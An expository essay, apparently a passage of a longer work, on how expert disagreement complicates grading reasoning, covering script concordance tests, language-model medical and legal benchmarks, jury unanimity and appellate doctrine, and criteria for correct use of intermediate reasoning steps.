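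### Reliability and criticism

The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. It is high when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and its maximum is 1. According to Fournier and colleagues, a one-hour test with 20 cases and 60 questions reaches values above 0.75.

Lambert and colleagues obtained 0.90 with a test on lung, urological and breast cancers. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee radiation oncologists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Senior trainees scored 76.5, almost the same as the specialists. This is good evidence that scores rise with experience in the field.

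Some of the choices behind these figures made the test look better. After looking at the results, Lambert and colleagues dropped 20 of the original 90 questions, mainly those that fitted poorly with the rest, which tends to raise alpha. The specialists also formed the panel, so the key reflected their own judgments. The researchers then removed the three specialists who disagreed most with the panel, because their total scores were unusually low. There was no evidence that these three were worse doctors, and the test was meant to give credit for legitimate disagreement.

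Bland and colleagues criticised the scoring rule and proposed measuring how far an answer lies from the centre of the panel's answers. They also thought a three-point scale would be enough. Goos and colleagues compared scoring methods on a test that 56 medical students took after a course on acute abdominal pain, with 16 surgeons as the panel. Reliability (alpha) was 0.75 under the usual partial-credit rule, 0.79 when they measured distance from the panel's average, and 0.68 when they accepted only the most popular answer. The partial-credit and distance scores correlated strongly, so the choice between them seems to matter less than one might expect from the dispute.

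In *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores* (2013), Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage raised more basic objections. The rule can give credit to answers in opposite directions, as if a finding could make a disease both more and less likely. Alpha does not reflect the possibility that a different panel would have produced a different key. Examinees can also raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale, whatever they think of the case.

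Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin defended the test the same year in a commentary, *Scoring the Script Concordance Test: Not a Black and White Issue*. The case for partial credit is that experienced clinicians interpret the same finding differently, so a key with one right answer would hide real variation in practice. This is a good reason not to give a minority answer zero, but it doesn't show that the minority is right, or that an answer deserves half credit because half as many people chose it as chose the most common answer. Fournier, Charlin and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that the best scoring method was still in dispute.

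Two physicians who agree completely about a patient may also choose different numbers because they read the scale's wording differently. In the version Fournier and colleagues suggest for diagnoses, −2 means "very unlikely" but +1 means "more likely". The first label describes how likely the disease is now, and the second describes a change in that likelihood.

A study by Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, shows that a good alpha proves little about a panel. They had ChatGPT-4o write a 32-question test and used six language-model configurations as the panel, consulting three systems with and without the course materials. Twenty-five students took the test, and alpha was 0.76, about the same as in tests with human panels.

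Hudon and colleagues conclude that models given course material can reliably simulate expert clinical reasoning, but they didn't compare the models' answers with a physician panel's. On a question about a normal oxygen level in suspected severe pneumonia, students earned an average credit of only 0.15. The scores can't show whether the students or the models misjudged the finding.

Models may also be poor stand-ins for a panel because their answers vary too little. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* put 180 questions from a pathology survey to three language models, with five prompts for each. The original 24 human experts had reached agreement on 78% of the questions. Each model's own answers agreed more often than that at every randomness setting, and Llama 3's reached 100% agreement at the lowest. An answer key built from such responses would give little credit to minority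 judgments that experts hold.

### What the credit leaves out

Even with a well-chosen human panel, the test scores only the judgment, not the reason behind it. In the case of the woman with abdominal pain, a surgeon might mark torsion as less likely because a positive pregnancy test points to an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. A student might give the same answer because they wrongly believe torsion doesn't happen in pregnancy. Under the key above, both would earn full credit.

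Another surgeon might recall that early pregnancy can produce an ovarian cyst, which makes torsion more likely. She might then decide that this offsets the case for ectopic pregnancy and mark 0, which earns half a credit. Her reasoning accounts for more of the relevant facts than the student's, but her score is lower.

A high score therefore shows that someone's judgments resemble the panel's. Fournier and colleagues infer that the person is using the information well. This is plausible over many varied cases, because a faulty rule will eventually give a different answer from the panel's. But a shortcut that usually leads to the popular answer would score nearly as well as sound reasoning, unless the test included cases where the two lead to different answers.

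### Language models on script concordance questions

In their preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy, Swamy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared four language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior physicians. Of the models, GPT-4o scored highest (63.6%), followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%).

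*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, expanded the comparison to ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The best models matched or beat students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior trainees or senior physicians. All of them did much worse than models usually do on medical multiple-choice questions.

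McCoy and colleagues attribute part of the gap to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and frequently failed to recognise that a finding should make no difference. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible in uncertain cases. The low scores of DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview fit this idea, but o3, which was also trained this way, scored highest.

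The objection that Lineberry and colleagues raised in 2013 applies here too. If avoiding the ends of the scale raises a score, a model that often chooses the ends will lose marks even when it has the direction right. Some penalty is reasonable, because a doctor who treats weak evidence as decisive may order the wrong treatment. To check whether the models misread the evidence or only overstated its strength, researchers could rescore the answers on a three-point scale: less likely, no change and more likely.

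*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, follows beliefs about the diagnosis through a whole case. It has 194 cases written from the records of emergency patients. Each case lists three to five possible diagnoses and reveals the evidence in stages. At each stage, the model must rate how the new finding affects a diagnosis and rank the whole list. Two emergency physicians judged every stage independently and a third settled their disagreements, so the answer key has a single agreed answer, without the partial credit of a traditional panel.

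The two physicians chose the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues note that an earlier study of emergency diagnoses found a similar figure, 54%. The two physicians agreed more closely on the final ranking of the diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.77. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed answer.

Mehandru and colleagues measured agreement on individual updates on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure penalizes a rating one point from the key a quarter as much as a complete reversal from +2 to −2, so it is fairly lenient about overstatement. The eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. GPT-5.2 did no better with extended reasoning than without it. Claude 4.5 changed its ratings far more often with extended reasoning, and these changes were less consistent with its own rankings.

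Mehandru and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2 reached the correct final diagnosis through what they call incorrect intermediate reasoning. They detect such errors by comparing the model's ratings with the agreed answer, and a rating in the opposite direction may well be a mistake. But if two specialists give different ratings almost half the time, a one-point mismatch could mean only that the model agreed with the specialist whom a third physician overruled.

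The models did much better when the researchers gave them the physicians' reasons at each stage. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning named the correct final diagnosis in 70% of cases on its own and in 86% with the reasons for the current stage. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble updating their beliefs rather than lack medical knowledge. However, in one of the reasons they quote, a physician calls pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis", so some of the improvement may come from the models being told the answer.

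### When breast cancer specialists split

Doctors who accept the same evidence may also disagree about treatment because they weigh benefits and harms differently. At the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, specialists vote on treatment questions for which the evidence is unclear or conflicting. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 81 questions from the 2025 conference, where between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each.

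The models chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time. On questions with at least three options, they chose one of the two most popular answers 77% to 89% of the time. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, which tested DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and ChatGPT-4o, also found that these models agreed with the panel on 60% to 64% of questions.

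To measure how strongly the experts agreed, Oseledchyk and colleagues adjusted the winning share of the vote for the number of options, k:

consensus strength = 100 × (winning share − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

If 40% of the experts choose the most popular of four answers, the consensus strength is 100 × (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 20. A unanimous vote gives 100. The models agreed with the most popular answer less than half the time when consensus was weak, and 75% to 100% of the time when it was nearly unanimous.

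Oseledchyk and colleagues take this to mean that models amplify the prevailing evidence and do less well when it is contested. But even a model that reasoned exactly like the panel would be expected to show lower agreement on contested questions, because the panellists agree less with each other on them. A panellist picked at random has a 40% chance of agreeing with an answer that won 40% of the vote, and a 95% chance if it won 95%.

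The models' written reasons are more informative than the votes. Oseledchyk, a breast cancer oncologist, reviewed the models' reasoning on the 40 questions where no more than two of the four models picked the winning answer. He found gaps in knowledge or poor reasoning in 18. In one of these, the models assumed that an immunotherapy that helps before surgery would also help after it, although trials after surgery had been negative. In another 14, the reasoning was technically correct but prioritized different, still acceptable considerations. In the remaining 8, he thought the models had offered an insight that the panel had underweighted.

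By this count, more than a third of the questions on which the models disagreed with the panel involved a defensible alternative, and a test that accepted only the winning answer would have marked all of these wrong. The exact share is uncertain, because one reviewer made all the judgments and knew how the panel had voted. One of the 8 supposed insights was especially hard to classify. All four models used the stage of a patient's cancer after initial treatment to decide whether she should receive a drug, but the relevant trials had used the stage before that treatment. The reviewer noticed the mismatch but still counted the answer in the models' favour, because it raised a reasonable case for giving less treatment to patients whose tumours had disappeared.

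## How lawyers and judges reach one result by different routes

Unlike the breast cancer specialists, who disagreed about what to do, lawyers often agree on the result but disagree about the reasons for it. Judges publish their reasons, so anyone can see these disagreements, and courts have had to work out when they matter. Some legal decisions are valid if any sound reason supports them, but others are valid only if they are based on a particular reason.

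### Four judges and a wet floor

Suppose a shopper slips on a freshly mopped supermarket floor and breaks her wrist. Nobody had put out a warning sign. She sues, and four judges all find the supermarket liable.

The first judge applies a safety regulation that requires a sign beside any wet floor the public can walk on. The floor was wet, the public could walk on it and there was no sign, so the supermarket broke the regulation. In many American states, that is enough to prove carelessness.

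The second judge ignores the regulation and weighs a legal standard, reasonable care. She considers how likely a fall was, how badly it could hurt someone and how easily the staff could have prevented it. The American judge Learned Hand wrote this balance as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour:

careless if B < P × L

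B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose putting out a sign costs $1 in employee time, and an unmarked wet floor carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 injury. Then B is $1, which is less than P × L, or $5, so leaving out the sign was careless. In practice, judges rarely have such numbers.

The third judge reasons by analogy to precedent. In an earlier case, a court held a railway liable when a passenger slipped on a newly washed platform. The judge has to decide whether the differences between the cases matter. A shopper isn't a passenger, but both were walking where the owner had invited them. If the railway had lost only because a special law made it pay for every injury on its platforms, the analogy would fail.

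The fourth judge finds that the supermarket broke the regulation, and adds that it would have been liable for lack of reasonable care anyway. Lawyers call these independent alternative grounds because each is enough to support the result on its own. The result is overdetermined, as was the dismissal of the investor's late claim against her auditors.

If the staff had put out a sign but left a thick layer of soap on the floor, the first judge's argument would fail but the second's would still hold. If a higher court overruled the railway decision, only the third judge would need a new argument. The rule, the standard and the analogy are therefore separate routes, and the fourth judge used two of them.

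### Agreement without a shared theory

All four judges think the supermarket should have warned its customers, but they might disagree about why a shop owes its customers a warning. One might say that a shop can prevent falls more cheaply than its customers can, and another might say that anyone who invites the public in must respect their safety.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Cass Sunstein argued that people in legal disputes usually try to avoid this deeper argument. They agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, and leave the fundamental principle open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this helps keep society stable and lets people with different values show each other respect. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996), he gave analogical reasoning as an example. Two judges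 can agree that the supermarket is like the railway without agreeing on a theory of negligence.

People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people write a constitution, while agreements on particular practices help them live under it.

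Sunstein's lawyers agree on a narrow reason as well as the result. A verifier can fairly expect a model to give such a reason ("the shop could easily have warned her"). Requiring the principle behind it would be less fair, because competent lawyers differ on that principle and often leave it out.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked more of judges. His ideal judge, Hercules, looks for the best principle that fits a court's past decisions. But as Kornhauser and Sager point out in *The Many as One* (2004), the principle has to fit the results of those decisions, not the reasons earlier judges gave. So even on Dworkin's view, a later judge may keep a result and replace the reasoning behind it.

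### Two experts and 40 human rights cases

Lawyers can also differ about which facts support a result. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the relevant facts in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. One had worked at the court as a case lawyer, and the other had been a trainee there for three months.

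Many applicants claim violations of several articles of the Convention, so the 40 cases produced 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts read the court's statement of the facts, knowing which article the applicant had invoked, and predicted whether the court had found a violation. They also highlighted the words that made a violation more or less likely. In earlier studies, experts were told that there was a violation and asked to mark the support for it. Xu and colleagues thought this could distort the marks of an expert who disagreed with the court.

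They measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The experts' average kappa was 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4.

The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. Calculating roughly from these averages and the kappa of 0.24, both experts marked the same 150 or so words. A model trained to imitate one expert would be scored as wrong much of the time if the other's marks were the answer key.

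Xu and colleagues then looked for features of the cases that went with low agreement. Agreement was much lower for secondary complaints, which the court's public database often omits, with kappa averaging 0.09 compared with 0.28 for the other pairs. It was also much lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, where kappa averaged 0.15 compared with 0.26 for the other pairs. Cases with more paragraphs of facts tended to have lower agreement too.

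Article 6 contains many separate guarantees, and the experts did not know which the applicant had invoked. One expert might mark the dates because she suspects the trial took too long, while the other marks a passage about a witness. They would then be answering different questions, so their different marks would reflect a fault in the task rather than two routes to one answer.

Xu and colleagues expected experts to agree less when the law was uncertain, so they tested cases on which the court's own judges had split. The experts agreed more on these cases (about 0.34, compared with 0.22). The researchers suggest that the law may have settled since the judges voted. Agreement was not clearly different on cases that the court had listed as especially significant. The study is therefore good evidence that two lawyers can rely on different facts, but it only weakly supports the explanation that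 the law allows several routes.

Xu and colleagues report that the experts' marks matched better when the experts predicted different outcomes, and suggest that the experts picked the same facts but read them differently. This result is hard to interpret because, according to their description of the coding, the higher figure belongs to the pairs on which the experts made the same prediction.

The researchers also compared six prediction models with the experts, using a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Agreement between the models and the experts was low, with a kappa between 0.09 and 0.12, but the experts reached only 0.24 with each other, which is a fairer benchmark than 1. Giving the models the text of the article made their predictions more accurate but hardly changed their agreement with the experts. Even identical marks would not prove identical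 reasoning, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because two people can highlight the same sentence for different reasons.

### Steps that the judge left out

More recent studies have looked at the steps in judges' arguments. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) had two law students map the arguments in 42 American tax opinions on corporate reorganisations. The students labelled passages as rules, analysis or conclusions and drew arrows from each passage to the one it supported. They could add an intermediate conclusion where the judge had left one out. They mapped ten of the opinions independently.

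The students agreed fairly well about what kind of statement a passage was, averaging 0.65 on a scale similar to kappa. They agreed less about the arrows between passages. Under the most lenient way of matching their passages, kappa was 0.36 for direct arrows and 0.59 for whether any chain of arrows led from one passage to another. Two readers can agree that a rule supports a conclusion but disagree about the steps in between. Part of the gap between the two kappa values comes from the measure, because different arrows can connect the same two passages.

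The students' agreement on when to add unstated intermediate conclusions was no better than chance. In one comparison of 64 places where a student could have added such a step, both students did so in 2, only one did in 21, and neither did in 41. These figures don't cover what the added steps said. The students' instructions were to add a step only when strictly necessary, and they evidently disagreed about what was necessary. A reference chain that includes unstated steps will therefore partly reflect the habits of the person who wrote it.

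Judges may also apply a rule without naming it. In France, a judge who writes that a tenant's growing debt doesn't prove bad faith is applying Article 2274 of the Civil Code, which presumes good faith. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked two legal experts whether each of 1,015 passages from French decisions applied a particular article without naming it. The experts agreed on 66.6% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.33. One answered yes to half of the passages and the other to two-thirds, so they disagreed partly because one saw a rule at work more readily. A third expert, who settled the disputes, answered no in 93% of them, often because the passage only described facts or a party's claims.

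These passages were unusually hard because Floro and colleagues had kept only those for which OpenAI's o3 model had answered yes. When they gave the experts 100 passages that o3 had rejected, the two experts agreed on 98. The 66.6% figure therefore describes borderline cases, not French decisions in general.

Some features of legal reasoning are much easier to identify. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), annotators reached an agreement of about 0.95 when they marked arguments from case law. According to the same study, many legal datasets have only one annotator or don't report agreement, so users can't tell how much another lawyer would have changed the answer key.

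In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), one expert marked the relevant facts in ten European human rights cases, and two automatic methods extracted the words that had most influenced a model's prediction. A second expert then judged whether each set of marks supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one, so a set could pass without matching the first expert's. The study found that the models' apparent reasons still differed substantially from those of legal experts. This is stronger evidence against the models than a poor match with one person's marks would be, though it comes from only ten cases.

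### When jurors must agree on how

A jury gives a verdict without reasons, so courts have had to decide how much the jurors must agree on. *Reaching Agreement on When Jurors Must Agree* gives the example of a burglar who may have broken in with a screwdriver or a crowbar. If six jurors believe each version, all twelve still believe that he broke in.

The question is harder when the versions describe different kinds of wrongdoing. In 1978 a highway worker in Arizona found the body of Lorimer Grove, 74, who had been strangled. Police later stopped a man named Schad, who was driving Grove's Cadillac. Under Arizona law, a killing was first-degree murder if the killer planned it or if it happened during a robbery. The prosecutor argued both theories, and the jurors convicted Schad without having to agree on one. He challenged the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to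 four in *Schad v. Arizona* (1991).

Justice Souter, writing for four of the five, treated planning and robbery as two means of proving one element of the crime, a sufficiently guilty state of mind. Courts had long let jurors disagree about means. In 1898 the Supreme Court had upheld a murder conviction on a charge that the victim died by both shooting and drowning. But Souter thought there had to be a limit. A state could not create an offence called "Crime" and convict someone because some jurors believed he had embezzled money and others that he had driven recklessly.

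Souter found no single test for this limit. A lower court had asked whether the alternatives belonged to "distinct conceptual groupings", and had put receiving stolen cars in one group and selling them in another. Souter objected that both could also belong to one group, trafficking in stolen cars. Anyone who counts the routes to an answer faces the same problem. Souter looked instead at history and at whether people could reasonably consider the two states of mind equally blameworthy. He concluded that Arizona's law was acceptable on both grounds.

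Justice Scalia supplied the fifth vote and relied on history alone. He imagined a case in which a woman's burned body is found in a house and there is strong evidence that the defendant meant to kill her. Six jurors think he strangled her and started the fire by accident, and six think he set the fire to kill her. Scalia thought it would be absurd to free the defendant because of that disagreement.

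The Court reached a different result in *Richardson v. United States* (1999, available on FindLaw). Richardson ran a Chicago gang that sold heroin and cocaine. Prosecutors charged him with running a drug enterprise, a crime that requires a "continuing series of violations" of the drug laws. The trial judge told the jurors that they had to agree that he had committed at least three violations, but not on which three. The Supreme Court held that they also had to agree on which ones.

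Suppose the prosecution alleges six violations. Half the jurors believe the defendant committed only the first three, and the other half believe only the last three. All 12 agree that there were three violations, but no more than six agree on any one of them. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, noted that the drug laws had about 90 numbered sections, which covered acts as different as removing a label and dealing in large quantities. If jurors could skip the details, they might convict a defendant because of a bad reputation. Breyer also relied on the wording of the law and on a tradition of requiring jurors to agree that a defendant had broken a particular law.

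English courts make a similar distinction. In *R v Brown* (1984), the prosecution alleged that the defendant had made several false statements to persuade people to invest. Any one of them was enough for guilt, but the Court of Appeal held that the jurors had to agree on at least one particular statement. Judges now give a "Brown direction" to that effect when a charge contains alternatives of this kind. In *R v Giannetto* (1996), by contrast, the jurors did not have to agree on whether a man had killed his wife himself or had got someone else to do it, because either would make him guilty of her murder.

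Jurors may therefore combine routes only when all of them are sure of the same wrong. Otherwise, the combination would hide the prosecution's failure to prove any one wrong to all of them. In 2020, *Ramos v. Louisiana* extended the unanimous-verdict requirement to state trials for serious crimes, but that requirement doesn't determine what jurors must agree on.

### Courts and agencies on appeal

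An American appeals court can uphold a lower court's judgment on any ground that the record supports, even if the lower judge relied on a wrong one. If the judge who dismissed the investor's claim had misread the time limit, the appeals court could still uphold the dismissal because the auditors owed her no duty. Its task is to review the judgment, and sending the case back would waste time if the lower court had to reach the same result. But if the new ground depends on a disputed fact that only a jury may decide, the appeals court can't decide that fact itself.

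By contrast, a court reviewing a government agency's decision generally considers only the grounds the agency relied on. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering a plan to reorganise it. The commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. It based its order on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the order. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court refused to consider them because the commission had not acted on them, and sent the case back.

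The commission reached the same result again on the same facts, but this time the grounds it gave were its own experience and the purposes of the law it administered. The Court upheld the order in 1947.

The Court would uphold the order only on the ground the commission had stated, because Congress had entrusted the decision to the commission. Whether managers should profit from such purchases was partly a question of policy, so judges who upheld the order for a reason of their own would have been making the policy themselves. Courts make an exception when the law allows the agency only one result, since the agency then has no choice to make.

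### What a divided majority decides

When judges agree on a result for different reasons, the case is decided, but lower courts still need to know which rule to follow. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court instructed lower courts to follow the position of the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds.

*Marks* interpreted the Court's 1966 decision that Massachusetts could not ban the novel *Fanny Hill* as obscene. Three justices would have allowed a ban only if a book was utterly without social value. Two others thought the Constitution prohibited such bans altogether, and a sixth would have allowed them only for hard-core pornography. *Marks* treated the three justices' narrow view as the rule. The two justices who opposed all bans would also have protected any book with some social value, so a majority would have supported the results of applying that rule.

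A later court can follow the narrowest ground only when one ground fits inside another. If one judge dismisses an investor's claim against auditors because it is late and another because the auditors owed her no duty, neither ground is narrower. A later court would learn little about a claim with only one of these defects. The Supreme Court agreed to consider how lower courts should treat such decisions in *Hughes v. United States* (2018), but resolved the case without answering that question.

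*Schad* was a divided decision, since Scalia rejected part of Souter's reasoning. When the Court applied it in *Richardson*, Breyer cited both opinions for the same point, that the Constitution restricts crime definitions that let jurors convict while disagreeing about means, at least where the definition risks serious unfairness and has no support in history or tradition.

### Three judges and two issues

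Even judges who agree on a legal rule can produce a majority for a result without a majority for any reason behind it. Kornhauser and Sager illustrate this "doctrinal paradox" with a breach of contract claim, in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
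| Second judge | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second judge thinks the conduct would have broken the contract if the contract had been valid. If the court votes on the result, the defendant wins by two to one. If it votes on each issue and then applies the rule, one majority finds the contract valid, another finds a breach, and the defendant loses.

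If the court counts results, it respects each judge's conclusion but can't give a reason that a majority accepts, because two of the three judges reject each defence. If it counts issues, it can explain its decision coherently, but the defendant must pay even though two of the three judges think he shouldn't. The philosopher Philip Pettit favours reasons over results in political decisions, because he thinks a group may impose something on its members only if it has democratically accepted the propositions that require it. In an earlier article on courts, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither method is always better, and that judges should openly acknowledge the conflict and choose a method for the case.

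Some groups can safely ignore their members' reasons when making a decision. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro for its food. Jane thinks the ribs are better but prefers the bistro because it is nearby. Lisa wants ribs. Most of the friends care chiefly about the food, and most think the ribs are better, but the group should clearly go to the bistro because two of the three prefer it. Their reasons can be ignored because each friend is the final authority on her own preferences. A judge's view, however, can be wrong by a standard independent of the judge, so other people have grounds to ask for the reasons behind it.

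With three issues, a vote on each issue can contradict even a unanimous vote on the result. Suppose a claim requires a duty, a breach and a loss, and each of three judges rejects a different one. All three would dismiss the claim, but each condition still has the support of two judges, so a vote on the issues would make the defendant liable.

A researcher who builds a reference chain by majority vote on each step could run into the same problem, because the finished chain could lead to an answer that every expert rejects. Brena and colleagues avoided this risk because their adjudicator, a law professor, chose one student's complete map of each opinion instead of merging the two. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) describes a dataset whose makers settled on a single set of reasons through discussion with legal experts. They caution that a single correct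 version may hide real differences among lawyers. Keeping each expert's route whole would preserve those differences and ensure that every route in the key was accepted by at least one expert.

### Which purposes require a particular route

When a court only needs to settle a dispute between two parties, any sound ground is usually enough. An appeals court can therefore uphold a lower judge's decision for different reasons, and jurors can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about whether the defendant used a screwdriver or a crowbar.

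A particular route is required when someone other than the reviewer has the right to choose it, as the commission did in *Chenery*. It is also required when other people will rely on the reason, because a court can't follow a precedent without knowing what the earlier case decided. In criminal trials, jurors must agree on the same violation when a verdict without that agreement could hide a failure of proof.

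The same distinctions apply to legal work given to a language model. If a lawyer asks whether the investor's claim will fail, the model can correctly rely on either the late filing or the missing duty. But when she asks why the judge dismissed the claim, only the judge's own ground is correct, even if the other is equally good law. A model defending an agency's order also errs if it replaces the agency's argument with a better one. A tester therefore has to establish what the answer will be used for before deciding which routes to accept.

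## What counts as correct use of an intermediate step

After deciding which routes to accept, a tester must decide what counts as using one correctly. Suppose a judge dismisses an investor's claim, writing that she sued too late. The tester could look for that step in an answer key, check that it is true, work out whether an earlier filing date would have changed the ruling, or try to find out whether the date was the judge's real reason. These checks all give the same result only in easy cases.

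### Five criteria

Let m be the step that the tester wants to check. Each criterion below is a possible definition of using m correctly.

1. Match: m appears both in the reasoner's route and in the reference chain.
2. Support: m is true, and by the standards of the field it adequately supports the next step, given what the reasoner has already established.
3. Dependence: if m changes and the other facts of the case stay the same, the answer changes to one that competent practitioners would accept for the new facts.
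4. Range: across a stated set of cases, the answer varies with m as practitioners say it should, at least a stated share of the time.
5. Basis: the reasoner gives the answer because of m.

A tester can check match and support by reading what the reasoner wrote, but needs further cases to check dependence and range. Basis concerns what happened inside the reasoner, so the tester has to infer it.

A looser definition of dependence would require only that the answer be acceptable after the change, whether or not the answer changed. A judge who never looked at the date would then pass this test on the investor's claim, because the auditors owed the investor no duty and dismissal is correct whatever the date.

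### Five hard cases

Suppose a judge dismisses an investor's claim against a company's auditors because she sued too late and because they owed her no duty. He would have dismissed it on either ground alone. The late filing is the intermediate step the tester is checking, and the judge used it correctly.

A cardiologist sees a breathless man with swollen ankles and prescribes a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete salt and water. As a student, she learned that a weak heart makes the kidneys retain salt and water. That knowledge has since become encapsulated, so she now goes straight from the patient's appearance to the drug. Her decision is sound, but it is debatable whether she used the step about the kidneys.

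A trainee reads "ketoacidosis?" in an ambulance crew's note and accepts the diagnosis. He then calculates the anion gap, finds it high and writes a faultless derivation of the diagnosis from it. He would have made the same diagnosis if the gap had been normal, so he didn't use that step to reach it.

At a clinic for young people with type 1 diabetes, every patient with a blood sugar above 30 mmol/l has so far turned out to have ketoacidosis. A doctor there diagnoses it from blood sugar alone and has never been wrong, though her method would fail elsewhere.

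A lawyer reads in a file that an investor sued a company's auditors after seven years, one year too late, and predicts that the claim will fail. The date in the file is a typing error, and she actually sued after five years, which was in time. The claim will still fail because the auditors owed her no duty, but the lawyer never considered that. His prediction is correct, but he reached it through a false step.

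| Case and step | Correct use? | Match | Support | Dependence | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two active grounds: late filing | Yes | Pass if the key lists this ground | Pass | Fail | Pass on claims where a duty exists | Pass |
| Compressed expertise: salt retention | Disputed | Fail | Nothing written to check | Pass if she still applies the mechanism | Pass if she still applies the mechanism | Disputed |
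| Recited mechanism: high anion gap | No | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Local association: very high sugar | Disputed | Fail | Pass in this clinic | Fail | Pass in this clinic | Pass |
| False step: late filing | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass on claims where a duty exists | Pass |

In two of the failures under dependence, the answer changes when it should stay the same. If the clinic doctor's patient had a sugar of 10 but the same ketones and acidity, the doctor would wrongly rule out ketoacidosis. If someone corrected the date in the file, the lawyer would wrongly predict that the claim could go ahead.

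Three of the cases have a clear verdict. Each criterion alone can give the wrong verdict in at least one of them, but requiring both support and basis gives the right verdict in all three. The judge meets both conditions, the trainee lacks the right basis, and the lawyer's step is false. Many philosophers define justified belief in much the same way.

### Having a reason and believing because of it

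The basing relation holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, illustrates it with two jurors who have heard the same strong evidence of guilt. Miss Knowit thinks the defendant is guilty because of the evidence, and Miss Not thinks so because he looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification, meaning good reasons for the conclusion, but only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, meaning that her belief itself is justified. Like Miss Not, the trainee who recited the anion gap had good reasons for the conclusion but did not base the belief on them.

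In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye gives an example of a belief wrongly based on a wish. Anna and Barry have both done very well in a course, so they have the same evidence that they will get an A. Both expect one, Anna because of her results and Barry because he hopes for it.

Most theories say that a reason is the basis of a belief if it causes the belief in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is necessary because many causes aren't reasons. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but it isn't her reason for holding them. Similarly, a part of a language model that only helps to parse a question can affect the answer without being a step towards it.

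A belief can also cause another belief without supporting it. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, you see Sylvia, become flustered, and spill hot tea on your leg. You then believe that your leg hurts. You wouldn't have believed this if you hadn't seen Sylvia, but seeing her is no evidence that your leg hurts.

Kevin McCain handles the tea example by counting only a belief's direct causes as its bases. The pain directly causes the belief that your leg hurts, while the sight of Sylvia causes it only indirectly. The drawback is that the early steps of a long argument no longer count as bases for its conclusion. If a physician infers ketones from missed insulin, and acidosis from the ketones, only the ketones are a basis for her belief in acidosis. McCain replies that the belief still depends on the missed insulin, even though that isn't its basis. Ye instead requires that a reason cause the belief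 because the person thinks it supports the belief. This requirement excludes the sight of Sylvia and keeps the early steps of long arguments, but it is hard to apply when nobody can observe what the reasoner thinks supports the belief.

### Whether recognising a good reason is enough

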